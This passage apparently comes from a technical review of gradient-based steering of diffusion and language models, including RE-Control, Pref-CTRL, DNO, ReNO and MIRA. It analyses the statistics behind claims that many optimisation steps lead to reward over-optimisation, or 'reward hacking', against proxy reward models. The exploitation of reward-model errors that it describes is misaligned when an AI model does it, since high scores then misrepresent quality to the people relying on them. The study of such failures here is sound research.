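If the five settings were tested on the same prompts, the true error could be smaller or larger than 0.035. An unusually hard batch would lower all five scores together, so most of that noise would cancel in a comparison between settings, which would make the error smaller and the decline more convincing. But the three reward models would share that batch too, so averaging over them would remove less noise than calculated. The agreement between the three RM-Bench rows, with falls of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, would also be weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments. Comparing the scores prompt by prompt would settle this, but the published averages don't allow it.

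A more troubling problem is that the M = 3 results don't match the main table, which nominally uses the same settings. The judge's scores at M = 3, averaged over the reward models, compare as follows.

| Prompts | Main results, M = 3 | Step-count experiment, M = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2 | 4.25 | 4.26 |
| JudgeBench | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| RM-Bench | 4.04 | 4.08 |

On JudgeBench, the gap between the two runs is as large as the height of the peak, so replacing 4.02 with 3.96 would make the curve flat from M = 1 to M = 5. On RM-Bench, the main result for M = 3 is almost the same as the supposedly collapsed score at M = 5.

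This doesn't refute the pattern. Many of the standard errors in the step-count experiment are two or three times as large as in the main results, which suggests that it used fewer prompts. Those prompts may also have been easier, in which case the main results can't be placed on the step-count curve. But the comparison shows that a new sample can shift these averages by 0.04 to 0.06, and most of the changes in the step-count experiment are no bigger than that.

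The judge's score on JudgeBench is highest at M = 3 with all three reward models, which makes the peak a little more credible than the 1.4 standard errors alone would. If the best setting were random and independent for each model, all three would coincide one time in 25. The models probably shared their prompts, so the coincidence is less remarkable than that.

The rewards are noisier still. By the same method, the standard error is about 0.22 for both the 0.15 rise on JudgeBench between M = 3 and M = 4 and the 0.11 fall on RM-Bench at the fifth step, so neither change is distinguishable from zero. One can be fairly confident that the fifth step made the RM-Bench responses slightly worse by the judge's ratings. But because the reward could have risen or fallen at that step, the data can't distinguish over-optimisation from an optimiser that failed to raise the reward.

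The word "collapses" is hard to justify. A fall of 0.09 could come from one response in eleven losing a full point while the rest stayed the same. When Tejaswi and colleagues halved the number of denoising steps with the 1.7B reward model, EntRGi's score on RM-Bench fell from 4.04 to 3.72, more than three times as large a drop. Their graph plots changes relative to M = 1 rather than the scores themselves, which makes small changes look large.

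### A reliable range of three to four steps

Tejaswi and colleagues conclude that M = 3 to 4 is a reliable range, in which the reward and the judge's score both improve consistently. They also conclude that increasing M drastically can lead to reward hacking, and that the best M varies between datasets. They leave the reason for this variation to future work.

M = 3 and M = 4 do look safe. Compared with M = 1, the judge's score never falls by more than about 0.01 at either setting, and the reward is higher on all three sets. But "consistently" is too strong. At M = 3, the judge's score is clearly above its M = 1 level only on JudgeBench. At M = 4, it is back to its M = 1 level on JudgeBench, and the gains are 0.04 on RM-Bench and 0.02 on RewardBench 2. Averaged over the three sets, the judge's scores for M = 1 to 5 are 4.11, 4.11, 4.12, 4.13 and 4.10.

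Most of the benefit may come from the first step. In the main results, best-of-4 without steering has average judge scores of 4.14 on RewardBench 2, 3.90 on JudgeBench and 4.03 on RM-Bench. EntRGi with M = 1 scores higher by 0.13, 0.06 and 0.05, and no larger M adds more than a further 0.06 on any of the three. The comparison is rough because the samples may differ. Still, three steps take about twice as long to run as one, which is hard to justify for a user who cares more about the judge's score than the reward.

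Noise could scatter the peaks of three identical curves as widely as the observed peaks at M = 5, 3 and 4, so these peaks alone don't show that the best M varies between datasets. A fairer test is whether the same extra step has different effects on two datasets. Going from M = 4 to M = 5 changes the judge's score by −0.09 on RM-Bench and by +0.01 on RewardBench 2. The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.047, which puts it 2.2 standard errors from zero. This is moderate evidence that the fifth step hurts on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench 2, though this comparison was also picked after seeing the results. The evidence that the score peaks earlier on JudgeBench than on RM-Bench is much weaker.

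RewardBench 2 could also have a turning point beyond five steps. At M = 5, its reward was still rising and its judge's score had not begun to fall, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on the turning point. A run with 10 or 20 steps on the same prompts would show whether the score starts to fall just a few steps later than on the other sets or holds up for longer.

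## Editing a language model's hidden states with a learned value function

RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced for left-to-right language models, takes many more gradient steps, 30 to 200 for every token. Kong and colleagues raised the count far enough that an outside judge's ratings fell. Each step takes little compute because the gradient comes from a small value network instead of the reward model. But the value network only approximates the reward model, so its errors add to the reward model's own.

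Kong and colleagues trace the idea of adjusting a language model's internal state with gradients to earlier work on plug-and-play text generation, which used a separate classifier for each desired attribute of the text.

### Predicting the reward of an unfinished response

Unlike a diffusion language model, a left-to-right model has no draft of the rest of the answer for a reward model to score. The value network V therefore predicts the average reward of the finished response from the generator's internal state s_t at token t. If half the continuations from a state would get a reward of 2 and half would get 6, the correct value is 4.

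To train it, Kong and colleagues had the generator write one response to each training prompt, scored the finished responses with a reward model and recorded the state at every token. One of their two datasets was HH-RLHF, with 161,000 training examples in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. The training loss is

L = Σ (V(s_t) − sg(v_t))²

summed over all tokens and responses. At the last token, the target v_t is the actual reward. At every earlier token, it is V(s_t+1), the network's own prediction one token later, which the stop-gradient sg holds fixed. Only the final state is therefore compared with a real score, and information about that score works its way back to earlier tokens over many passes through the data.

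The value network V has only two or three layers, and its input is a single vector, the generator's last-layer state. It was trained only on unsteered responses, and steering moves the state away from that data. Steering also makes the prediction slightly wrong in principle, because V estimates the reward assuming the generator will write the rest of the response without steering.

### The edit at each token

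At each token, a correction u starts at zero and the method repeats the update

u ← u + α ∇V(s_t + u)

n times, where α is the step size. The generator then draws its next token from softmax(W(s_t + u)), where W is the matrix that turns the last-layer state into logits. Because Kong and colleagues edit only the last layer, the correction affects later tokens only through the word it leads the generator to choose.

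In EntRGi, the logits of very unlikely words barely move, but RE-Control's correction adds Wu to the logits regardless of the words' probabilities. A word with a one-in-a-million chance becomes a serious candidate once its logit has gained about 14 on the others, and enough steps can produce a gain that large.

Kong and colleagues say they aim to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, λ Σ‖u_t‖², on the size of the corrections. But the update contains no penalty term, so only a small α and a small n keep u short. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, u can't be longer than nαG. They chose the α and n that maximised the sum of the average reward and two simple text measures, diversity and coherence, on 1,000 held-out prompts. The table gives their choices and the results. The win rate is the share of responses that GPT-4 rated above the human-preferred response in the dataset. SHP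 is a collection of Reddit questions with ranked comments.

| Prompts | Generator | Step size | Steps per token | Reward, unsteered → steered | Win rate, unsteered → steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B | 0.5 | 30 | 5.89 → 6.21 | 57.6% → 75.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B | 0.2 | 200 | 3.44 → 3.51 | 42.3% → 58.0% |
| SHP | Vicuna-7B | 1.0 | 50 | −5.68 → −5.38 | 40.3% → 58.0% |
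| SHP | Llama3-8B | 1.0 | 30 | −4.64 → −4.39 | 56.3% → 71.0% |

Kong and colleagues give no error bars, but with about 300 prompts per win rate, the standard error of a difference is roughly 4 percentage points. Gains of 15 to 18 points are much larger than that. Steering was also fast, taking 0.85 hours to generate the HH-RLHF responses with Vicuna, compared with 0.60 hours without steering.

With Falcon, the reward hardly rises but the win rate gains almost as much as with Vicuna, so GPT-4's ratings and the reward model's scores are only loosely related here. The two measures also diverge for controlled decoding, a rival method that Kong and colleagues ran with the same value network. It uses the predicted values to reweight candidate tokens and takes no gradient steps. With Falcon, it reached a reward of 4.40, far above RE-Control's 3.51, but a win rate of only 49.6%. In an earlier version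 of the paper, Kong and colleagues suggested that this might be over-optimisation.

### Two proxies in a chain

RE-Control steers using a value network that approximates a reward model, which in turn approximates human judgements. Exploiting errors in the value network, like exploiting EntRGi's soft inputs, raises the predicted value but not the reward of the finished text. Exploiting errors in the reward model can be detected only with an external measure of quality. Telling the two failures apart therefore requires plotting the predicted value, the reward and the external quality measure.

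Kong and colleagues varied the step size α and the number of steps n separately on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts with Vicuna. As the step size grew, the reward rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to large steps making the correction inaccurate, which is ordinary overshooting.

As the number of steps grew, the reward rose, fell and then rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and response. Diversity is the share of two-word sequences in a response that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for three-word and four-word sequences. A response that repeats one word 128 times has a diversity of about 0.0000005, whereas Vicuna normally scores 0.82. The responses had therefore become repetitive and had little connection to the prompt.

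Kong and colleagues attribute the second rise to the search leaving one local optimum and moving towards another. However, the search optimises the value network's predictions, while the curve shows the reward model's scores for finished text. A more complete explanation might be that the value network's predictions first became inaccurate, which lowered the reward, and that further steps then produced degenerate text that the reward model overrates. The predicted values would help test this, but the sweep doesn't include them.

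In a separate experiment on the same dataset and generator, Kong and colleagues increased the number of steps and plotted the win rate as judged by GPT-4 against running time. The win rate also rose and then fell, which they attribute to reward hacking. This is better evidence of a real loss of quality than the small declines with EntRGi, because GPT-4 has no obvious connection to the reward model, and two crude text measures that share none of GPT-4's biases collapsed as well. It is still unclear whether the problem lay in the value network or the reward model. If the win rate fell while the reward was also falling, the value network had stopped tracking its target. If it fell during the reward's second rise, that would be over-optimisation of the reward model in the strict sense.

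Kong and colleagues' selection rule protects against the worst outcome. Diversity and coherence add up to about 1.4 for normal Vicuna text, so a total collapse would reduce their sum by more than four times the 0.32 that steering added to the reward. But a false claim in a fluent response would not lower either measure.

### Pref-CTRL: training the value network on preferences

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, kept RE-Control's update and changed how the value network is trained. HH-RLHF and SHP both consist of pairs in which people preferred one response, but RE-Control's loss uses only the reward model's score for each generated response. Pref-CTRL adds two terms. The margin loss is

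−log σ(V(s_pref) − V(s_rej))

where s_pref and s_rej are the generator's final states after reading the preferred and rejected responses. This is the Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models, and it gives the value network a direct link to people's choices. The link may add little new information, because the reward model in these experiments, UltraRM, had already learned from both datasets.

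The second term is a regulariser, meant to prevent over-optimisation:

(V(s_N) − V(s_pref))²

Here s_N is the final state of the generator's own response. Suppose UltraRM scores that response −5 and the value network scores the preferred one −3. The original loss pulls V(s_N) towards −5 and the regulariser pulls it towards −3, so if the two were equally strong, V(s_N) would settle at −4. The regulariser shrinks such gaps during training but doesn't limit how far a state can move during steering. It can restrain that movement only indirectly, by making the value function's slopes gentler.

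Ashrafi and colleagues generated responses to 1,000 prompts from each dataset with Vicuna-7B and Hermes 3 8B. Llama 3.3 70B, a DeepSeek model built on Llama 70B, and GPT-5.1 each compared these responses with the human-preferred ones. RE-Control's win rates ranged from 53.5% to 85.5%. The table shows the change from RE-Control in UltraRM reward and in percentage points of win rate.

| Prompts and generator | Added terms | Reward | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 |
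| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP, Vicuna | Margin | +0.04 | +5.4 | +0.9 | −3.3 |
| SHP, Vicuna | Margin and regulariser | +0.20 | +6.7 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| SHP, Hermes | Margin | −0.07 | +0.2 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| SHP, Hermes | Margin and regulariser | +0.14 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna | Margin | +0.05 | −1.2 | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna | Margin and regulariser | +0.12 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
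| HH-RLHF, Hermes | Margin | +0.02 | +1.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes | Margin and regulariser | +0.05 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

With both terms, all twelve win rates rise, but seven rise by 0.6 points or less. Ashrafi and colleagues mark even gains of 0.2 points as statistically significant, which is hard to understand, because 0.2 points on 1,000 prompts is two responses. Even if only those two verdicts changed, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance. The clear gains are on SHP with Vicuna when Llama or DeepSeek is the judge. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, almost none of that improvement appears.

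The comparison may also overstate Pref-CTRL's advantage. Ashrafi and colleagues ran both Pref-CTRL and RE-Control with 100 steps per token, whereas Kong and colleagues had chosen 30 for RE-Control on HH-RLHF with Vicuna at the same step size. The reward models differ, so 30 might not have been best here either. But if 100 steps took RE-Control past the point where more steps lower quality, part of Pref-CTRL's advantage is only that it tolerates excess steps better.

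The margin loss alone gave mixed results. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, the win rate fell from 85.4% to 82.5% with the DeepSeek judge and fell slightly with the other two, although the UltraRM reward rose. Ashrafi and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on separating good from bad responses can cause over-optimisation. The higher proxy reward and lower win rates fit that explanation, but both value networks used the same number of steps, so the result doesn't show that quality starts to fall after a certain number of steps. The evidence is also weak, because the largest fall is about 1.8 standard errors if the two win rates are independent, and across all four combinations the margin loss alone raised six win rates and lowered six. On SHP with Vicuna, the win rate rose 5.4 points with the Llama judge and fell 3.3 with GPT-5.1, so a study using only one of these judges would have reported a clear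 success or a failure, depending on the judge.

Adding the regulariser to the margin loss raised ten of the twelve win rates and the UltraRM reward in all four combinations. The regulariser seems to have made the value network a better guide to UltraRM. If it had worked mainly by limiting the optimisation, the reward would probably have fallen or stayed level while quality improved. It doesn't have this effect by itself, though. On SHP with Vicuna, the regulariser without the margin loss lowered the reward from −2.65 to −2.88.

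### A sweep scored by the value network's own teacher

Ashrafi and colleagues also varied the step size and the number of steps, using the full method on HH-RLHF with Hermes. The average reward peaked near a step size of 0.5 when they used 100 steps, and at 100 steps when they used a step size of 0.5. It fell when either setting was increased further, though it was fairly flat near the peak.

UltraRM produced both these rewards and the scores used to train the value network. The decline therefore shows the value network failing to predict the scores it was trained to predict. In Gao and colleagues' terms, UltraRM corresponds to the gold reward model and the value network to the proxy. The sweep did not measure quality independently of UltraRM, and that quality might have peaked well before or well after 100 steps.

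Ashrafi and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the generator itself on preference pairs. On HH-RLHF, the DPO model's average UltraRM reward was 0.18 lower than RE-Control's, but all three judges gave it a higher win rate, by 3 to 8 points. The setting that maximises UltraRM's score may therefore not be the one people would like best.

In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) avoid the value network's errors by scoring finished responses with the reward model instead. They add random noise to the same last-layer state, let the generator finish several responses, and score them. They then shift the average of the noise towards the corrections that led to high scores, and repeat. The method needs no gradient, and it includes a KL penalty that, for their choice of noise, is proportional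 to Σ‖u_t‖², which RE-Control limits only through its settings. Kanai and colleagues report higher rewards than RE-Control, but the search can still exploit the reward model's mistakes.

In their main experiments, Ashrafi and colleagues used 100 steps on every dataset, with a step size of 1 on SHP and 0.5 on HH-RLHF and two further datasets. They justify the larger step by SHP's greater complexity, and list as a limitation that good settings may vary across domains. This is plausible, but they have little evidence for it. They swept settings only on HH-RLHF, and they picked values close to those of Kong and colleagues, who had also used larger steps on SHP but with a different reward model than on HH-RLHF. The best step size depends on how steep the value network is, which depends on the scale of the rewards it learned to predict, so Kong and colleagues' larger steps on SHP could reflect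 the reward model as much as the prompts.

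## Optimising the noise behind an image for dozens or hundreds of steps

Gradient steering is simpler for images than for text because the gradient can run from the score back through the whole generation process, without soft embeddings or value networks. Researchers have run as many as 500 steps on a single image, which sometimes visibly damages it.

### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that developers have added to its training pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, a large set of independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and removes the noise a little at a time over perhaps 50 denoising steps. Some versions also add a little fresh noise at each denoising step. The noise and the prompt together completely determine the picture, so for a fixed prompt the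 picture is G(z), where z is all the noise and G is the generator.

Noise optimisation applies the basic gradient update to the noise z. It draws z at random, generates and scores the picture, moves z along the gradient and generates the picture again. Each gradient step therefore requires a complete generation, so 50 gradient steps with 50 denoising steps each take 2,500 forward passes through the network, plus the backward passes for the gradients. All the steps change the same z, whereas EntRGi discards most of its edits after each round. Steering during sampling instead nudges a single half-finished picture, for example towards a different class of object.

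Several groups had optimised the initial noise before Tang and colleagues published an early full study of the method, which they call Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). They also optimise the fresh noise added at every denoising step, which gives the optimiser about 50 times as many numbers to adjust, and the reward rises faster. DNO raised the average Aesthetic Score, a network's estimate of visual appeal, from 5.37 to 7.20 in three minutes per image, while best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten minutes.

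### A theorem about reward

Tang and colleagues derive their guarantee, that small enough steps raise the expected reward, from a standard inequality for smooth functions. With g for the gradient of the reward with respect to the noise, and L again for the limit on how quickly it can change, the inequality is

R(after) ≥ R(before) + (η − η²L/2) ‖g‖²

The bracketed term is positive when η is below 2/L. At η = 1/L, for example, the reward rises by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). Averaging over all starting noises gives the theorem.

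The proof holds for any smooth reward, even one unrelated to quality, such as the average brightness of the pixels. It also does not limit how strange the noise can become. Tang and colleagues describe the result as sampling from "an improved distribution", but only the reward is guaranteed to improve. The guarantee covers only plain gradient ascent, and their image experiments use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each component of the step.

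### The ring and the black duck

Two of their demonstrations show what can happen after many steps. In the first, they trained a small diffusion model to produce points spread evenly over a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre, then rewarded closeness to the point (1.4, 1.4), which lies well outside the ring, about 2 from the centre. After 1,000 gradient steps on the noise, every sample had left the ring. An ideal generator would turn any noise into a point on the ring, so the optimisation must have found noise for which the trained network was inaccurate.

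The second example used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and brightness as the reward. The duck looked blue after about 20 steps and was white after 50.

Tang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a high score can mislead. With a shortcut, the picture looks like the generator's ordinary output but has a feature that the reward model overrates. With an out-of-distribution output, the picture is one the generator would practically never produce from ordinary noise. Best-of-N can still favour shortcuts, but it largely avoids out-of-distribution outputs because it only selects among ordinary samples. A better reward model would remove shortcuts, while preventing out-of-distribution outputs requires some constraint on the optimiser. The two problems often occur together because reward models are unreliable on pictures unlike those they were trained on.

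The duck is an odd example of an out-of-distribution output, because a white duck is an ordinary picture that is out of place only for this prompt. The reward was brightness, which isn't a stand-in for quality, and the researchers chose it to conflict with the prompt so that failures would be easy to see. The example shows how far 50 steps can push a generator, but it is weak evidence of how soon a reward model trained on human preferences would cause trouble.

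### Why improbable noise misleads the generator

The network was trained only with Gaussian noise, whose length (the square root of the sum of the squares) varies little in high dimensions. The image model FLUX, for example, uses noise with 65,536 numbers, and its length is almost always between 254 and 258. The probability density is highest where every number is zero, but there is so little space around that point that a random draw practically never lands near it. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion all zeros, the picture showed nothing recognisable.

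Noise of the right length can still produce a poor picture. In another test, a quarter of the numbers were drawn at random and repeated four times. Each number was normal by itself and so was the total length, but the picture was poor again. Gradient steps can introduce this sort of pattern because they change thousands of numbers in a coordinated way.

Their remedy is a penalty on noise that looks improbable. It divides the noise into m groups of k numbers, usually pairs, and checks two things. The average of the groups should be close to zero, and their covariance matrix should be close to the identity, which means that each number has variance 1 and the numbers within a group are uncorrelated. If a is the length of the average group, the probability of a value at least this large in real Gaussian noise is at most

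p₁ = 2 exp(−m a² / 2k)

capped at 1. A similar bound, p₂, applies to the covariance. The method then maximises

R(G(z)) + γ E[log p₁ + log p₂]

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and E is an average over random reshufflings of the numbers. Reshuffling Gaussian noise makes it no less probable, so the noise should pass the checks in any order.

With 65,536 numbers in pairs, a is normally about 0.008, and p₁ stays at its cap of 1, so there is no penalty. If the first and second numbers of the pairs each average 0.01 across the array, p₁ is 0.39 and its logarithm is −0.9. If they each average 0.05, p₁ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and its logarithm is −40. A shift of 0.05 would be undetectable in a single number, but an average shift that large across the whole array is practically impossible by chance. At γ = 0.1, the setting for the aesthetic runs, the penalty for this shift would subtract 4 points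 from the reward.

Tang and colleagues tested the penalty by rewarding brightness when the prompt asked for a black animal and darkness when it asked for a white one. They tracked two measures of how well the picture matched the prompt, including CLIPScore, which uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. With the penalty, the reward rose slightly more slowly, but both measures stayed higher throughout the run.

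They then optimised three learned rewards in turn: the Aesthetic Score, HPS v2 and PickScore. The last two are trained on people's choices between pictures. While optimising one score, they used the other two as external measures. Without the penalty, the Aesthetic Score rose and the other two fell, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. The penalty stopped the other two from falling without noticeably slowing the rise in the Aesthetic Score.

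The fall is more convincing than the recovery, because the three scorers may well overrate the same things. HPS v2 and PickScore use the same type of CLIP network, and the Aesthetic Score uses a smaller one. So level scores on the other two don't show that people would have found the pictures just as good.

### Shorter runs with four rewards

Most of DNO's computation comes from running 50 denoising steps for every update. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using generators distilled into a single denoising step. Each update then passes the gradient through the generator only once, and 50 updates take 20 to 50 seconds.

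ReNO (Reward-based Noise Optimization) limits itself to between 10 and 50 gradient steps, clips large gradients, and adds a penalty for noise of the wrong length. With d numbers in the noise, the added term is

K(z) = (d − 1) log ‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

which is highest when the length is √(d − 1). This is a weaker check than DNO's, and noise made of four identical quarters could pass it.

The reward is a weighted sum of HPS v2, PickScore, CLIPScore and ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences. Eyring and colleagues reasoned that a picture that exploits one model's weakness is less likely to score too highly on the others. Their results for different rewards, all with the generator SD-Turbo, partly support this. The colour score in the table comes from a question-answering model that checks whether objects have the colours given in the prompt.

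| Reward optimised | Colour score | Aesthetic Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.55 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| HPS v2 | 0.64 | 5.75 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 5.70 |

Optimising for CLIPScore or ImageReward improved the colours but made the images look somewhat worse, while optimising for the mixture of rewards improved both colours and appearance. When Eyring and colleagues left one reward out of the mixture, its score still rose for 80% to 95% of SD-Turbo's images.

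The colour gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the colour test and ImageReward both rely on BLIP, a model that links images and text, and ImageReward has by far the largest weight in the mixture once the scores are on a common scale. But human evaluations also favour ReNO. In the researchers' own study, people preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to SD-Turbo alone 77% of the time. In *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025), people rated how well pictures matched 200 prompts, and ReNO raised SD-Turbo's average from 0.46 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifty steps therefore seem able to produce real improvements.

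Kasaei and colleagues also varied the number of steps for their own method, which optimises several starting noises separately and keeps the picture with the highest reward. They chose four rewards that agreed well with human ratings. The benchmark scores rose until about 50 steps, then levelled off, and in some categories fell slightly. Two of the rewards are based on questions about the picture, as are parts of the benchmark, so human ratings might have started to decline earlier.

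ReNO returns the picture with the highest reward from the whole run. This protects against overshooting, where the reward falls, but not against over-optimisation, because if the reward rises until the end, ReNO returns the last picture however bad it looks. Eyring and colleagues briefly tried the Aesthetic Score as a reward and found that higher scores didn't always mean better pictures. They suspect this score is easier to exploit because it ignores the prompt, so it doesn't penalise a beautiful picture of the wrong thing.

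### Keeping the noise Gaussian for 500 steps

In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) optimised the noise for 500 steps on FLUX and compared several noise penalties. They measured quality every 100 steps with two preference models that the optimisation didn't use.

With the Aesthetic Score as the reward and no penalty, the reward kept rising while HPS v2 and ImageReward fell steadily, and the images became cartoon-like. This agrees with the DNO results, although the generator here is newer and one of the external measures is different.

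Their own penalty has two parts. The first compares the mean and the average square of the noise values with 0 and 1, the values expected for Gaussian noise. The second detects patterns by splitting the noise into waves of different frequencies. In Gaussian noise, all frequencies are about equally strong on average, whereas a repeated pattern is concentrated in a few of them. The penalty compares averages over groups of 16 frequencies with the expected strength, rather than forcing each frequency to match it, because individual frequencies vary in strength in real noise.

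Hwang and colleagues tested the penalties without any reward by using each one to turn a checkerboard into Gaussian noise. After 10,000 steps with ReNO's length penalty, the checkerboard was still clearly visible. DNO's penalty did better, but some structure remained and the resulting picture had unnatural textures. The new penalty produced a clean picture in about one-fiftieth of the time DNO's took. In the aesthetic runs, it also gave higher scores than both older penalties on the reward and both external measures at every check.

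With PickScore as the reward and prompts about shapes, textures and spatial relations, the external scores rose at first and then mostly levelled off, even without a penalty. With the previous reward, the same generator's scores declined steadily over 500 steps. Much of the difference may be because PickScore takes the prompt into account, though the prompts and the step size also changed.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the noise is Gaussian. Any such penalty is a proxy, like the reward model, because it is a finite list of tests, and an optimiser can find non-Gaussian noise that passes them all.

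### Restraining the picture instead of the noise

According to Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, restraining the noise is the wrong approach, because two nearly identical noise vectors can give very different pictures. They support this with examples and a proof for a simple one-dimensional process, in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds noise of variance σ². After many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting points z₁ and z₂ is approximately

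(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / 2σ²

when θ is greater than 1. With σ = 1 and starting points 0.1 apart, this is 0.015 for θ = 2 but about 50 for θ = 100. No single limit on the distance works for every generator.

The proof is a weaker objection to the earlier methods than it seems. For any fixed θ, halving the distance still divides the divergence by four. More importantly, DNO penalises noise for looking unlike a typical draw, not for moving away from its starting point. Two independent draws are far apart, and both normally give good pictures. A better objection is that an optimiser can search through typical-looking noise for the rare cases that give abnormal pictures. Experiments are needed to test whether it finds them.

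MIRA (Mitigating Reward Hacking) subtracts from the reward a multiple β of the KL divergence between the pictures produced from the optimised noise and those from the original noise. Nobody can compute this divergence directly for images, so Zhai and colleagues replace it in two stages. The divergence between final pictures can't exceed the divergence between the complete denoising paths that lead to them. Each step along a path is roughly Gaussian, so the second divergence reduces to a sum over the denoising steps:

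Σ σₜ² (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²)

Here s is the score function, the direction in which a half-finished picture xₜ becomes more probable, and z₀ is the original noise.

In the derivation, both terms are computed along the path that starts from the optimised noise. The published algorithm computes the first term only once, along the original path, so it is constant and doesn't affect the gradient. The remaining term favours noise with large ‖s‖². The penalty therefore doesn't measure distance from the original picture, and it can become negative, which a KL divergence can't. It may still be a useful restraint, but the derivation isn't a strong reason to expect that.

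The experiments compare MIRA with DNO after 50 gradient steps, and DNO generally includes its noise penalty. The table gives results for 45 animal prompts, with Stable Diffusion v1.5 as the model and the Aesthetic Score as the reward. The win rate is the share of prompts for which GPT-4o preferred the steered image to an unsteered one.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Win rate over unsteered |
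| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 5.37 | not reported | – |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.07 | 55.6% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42.2% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60.0% |

DNO achieved by far the highest reward and the lowest CLIPScore. In one example, DNO's picture scored highly but didn't contain the fly requested in the prompt. With only 45 prompts, neither DNO's 42% nor MIRA's 60% is clearly different from an even split.

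The human comparison gave a much clearer result. Zhai and colleagues showed 100 volunteers pairs of pictures in random order and asked which they would rather get for the prompt. MIRA won 80.3% of the comparisons with DNO, counting ties as half. The volunteers saw at most 50 pairs, but a margin this wide would still be unlikely by chance. It suggests that DNO's noise penalty had not protected quality over 50 steps. HPS v2 and PickScore had stayed level in DNO's own experiments, but they may not have reflected a decline that people could see. When the generator was SDXL, a larger model, and the reward was HPS v2, MIRA's win rate against DNO fell to 55.8%.

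Much of MIRA's success with the Aesthetic Score could come from changing the pictures very little. MIRA raised the reward by 0.28, while DNO raised it by 3.68. Best-of-50 got a larger increase than MIRA in a third of MIRA's running time. When Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA and best-of-50 equal running time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's picture for only 53% of the prompts.

The brightness results are better evidence for MIRA. It achieved 87% of DNO's gain in reward, and GPT-4o preferred its pictures to DNO's 78% of the time. However, GPT-4o was instructed to avoid oversaturated or completely white pictures, which DNO tends to produce.

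### Quality during the run and at the end

Zhai and colleagues also plotted how far the pictures drifted from the generator's normal output as the steps increased. DNO's drift grew substantially over the 50 steps, while MIRA's stayed near zero. But they measured drift with the formula MIRA uses as its penalty, so MIRA was bound to do well. MIRA also did better on a separate measure, which compares the finished pictures with 900 unsteered ones, scoring 0.063 against DNO's 0.281. They report that measure only for the end of the run.

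The experiments differ in which measures they followed along the way.

| Experiment | External measures at several step counts | Only at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues | Match to the prompt; two other preference scores | – |
| Eyring and colleagues | Benchmark scores for colour, shape and texture | Human preference; left-out rewards |
| Kasaei and colleagues | Benchmark scores | Human ratings |
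| Hwang and colleagues | Two preference scores, every 100 steps | – |
| Zhai and colleagues | CLIPScore, for the darkness reward | Human preference; GPT-4o win rate |

None of these studies asked people to rate pictures from successive steps of the same run. The automatic scores can show roughly where a decline begins, but all the human results compare finished pictures. People disliked DNO's pictures after 50 steps, but quality could have peaked at step 10 or step 40, or declined from the start. The checks by Hwang and colleagues are also too far apart to show a peak in the first 100 steps.

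This leaves open whether MIRA is better than stopping DNO sooner. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, DNO averaged an Aesthetic Score of 5.75 after one minute, slightly above what MIRA reached in five. The settings were not identical, but DNO's pictures after one minute might have been about as good as MIRA's after five. Zhai and colleagues remark that early stopping would give higher CLIPScores and lower rewards, but they didn't include an early-stopped DNO in the human comparison.

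## Steering an image towards a near or a distant goal

Reward guidance takes less compute than noise optimisation because it steers a single picture while the generator is still forming it, adding a push along the reward gradient to each sampling step. There are therefore as many gradient steps as sampling steps, so users control the optimisation mainly through the strength of each push. Penalties on the starting noise offer no direct protection because the pushes come later. How well a given strength works seems to depend partly on how far the requested picture is from what the generator would have made without guidance.

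### Tilting the generator towards the reward

Guidance aims to sample from the reward-tilted distribution,

p_reward(x) ∝ p_model(x) e^r(x)

which makes each picture more or less likely according to its reward r. Suppose a generator makes cats 90% of the time and dogs 10% of the time, and every dog scores 3 points more than every cat. The tilt multiplies the weight of dogs by e³, or about 20, so dogs now make up 69% of the pictures. If only one picture in a million had been a dog, the same tilt would raise that to about one in 50,000, and dogs would need a lead of nearly 14 points to make up half. Anything that the generator never makes keeps a probability of zero, as Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, point out.

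To reach this distribution, each push has to take into account the finished pictures that could follow from the current half-finished one. The value function does this:

V_t(x) = log E[e^r(X₁) | X_t = x]

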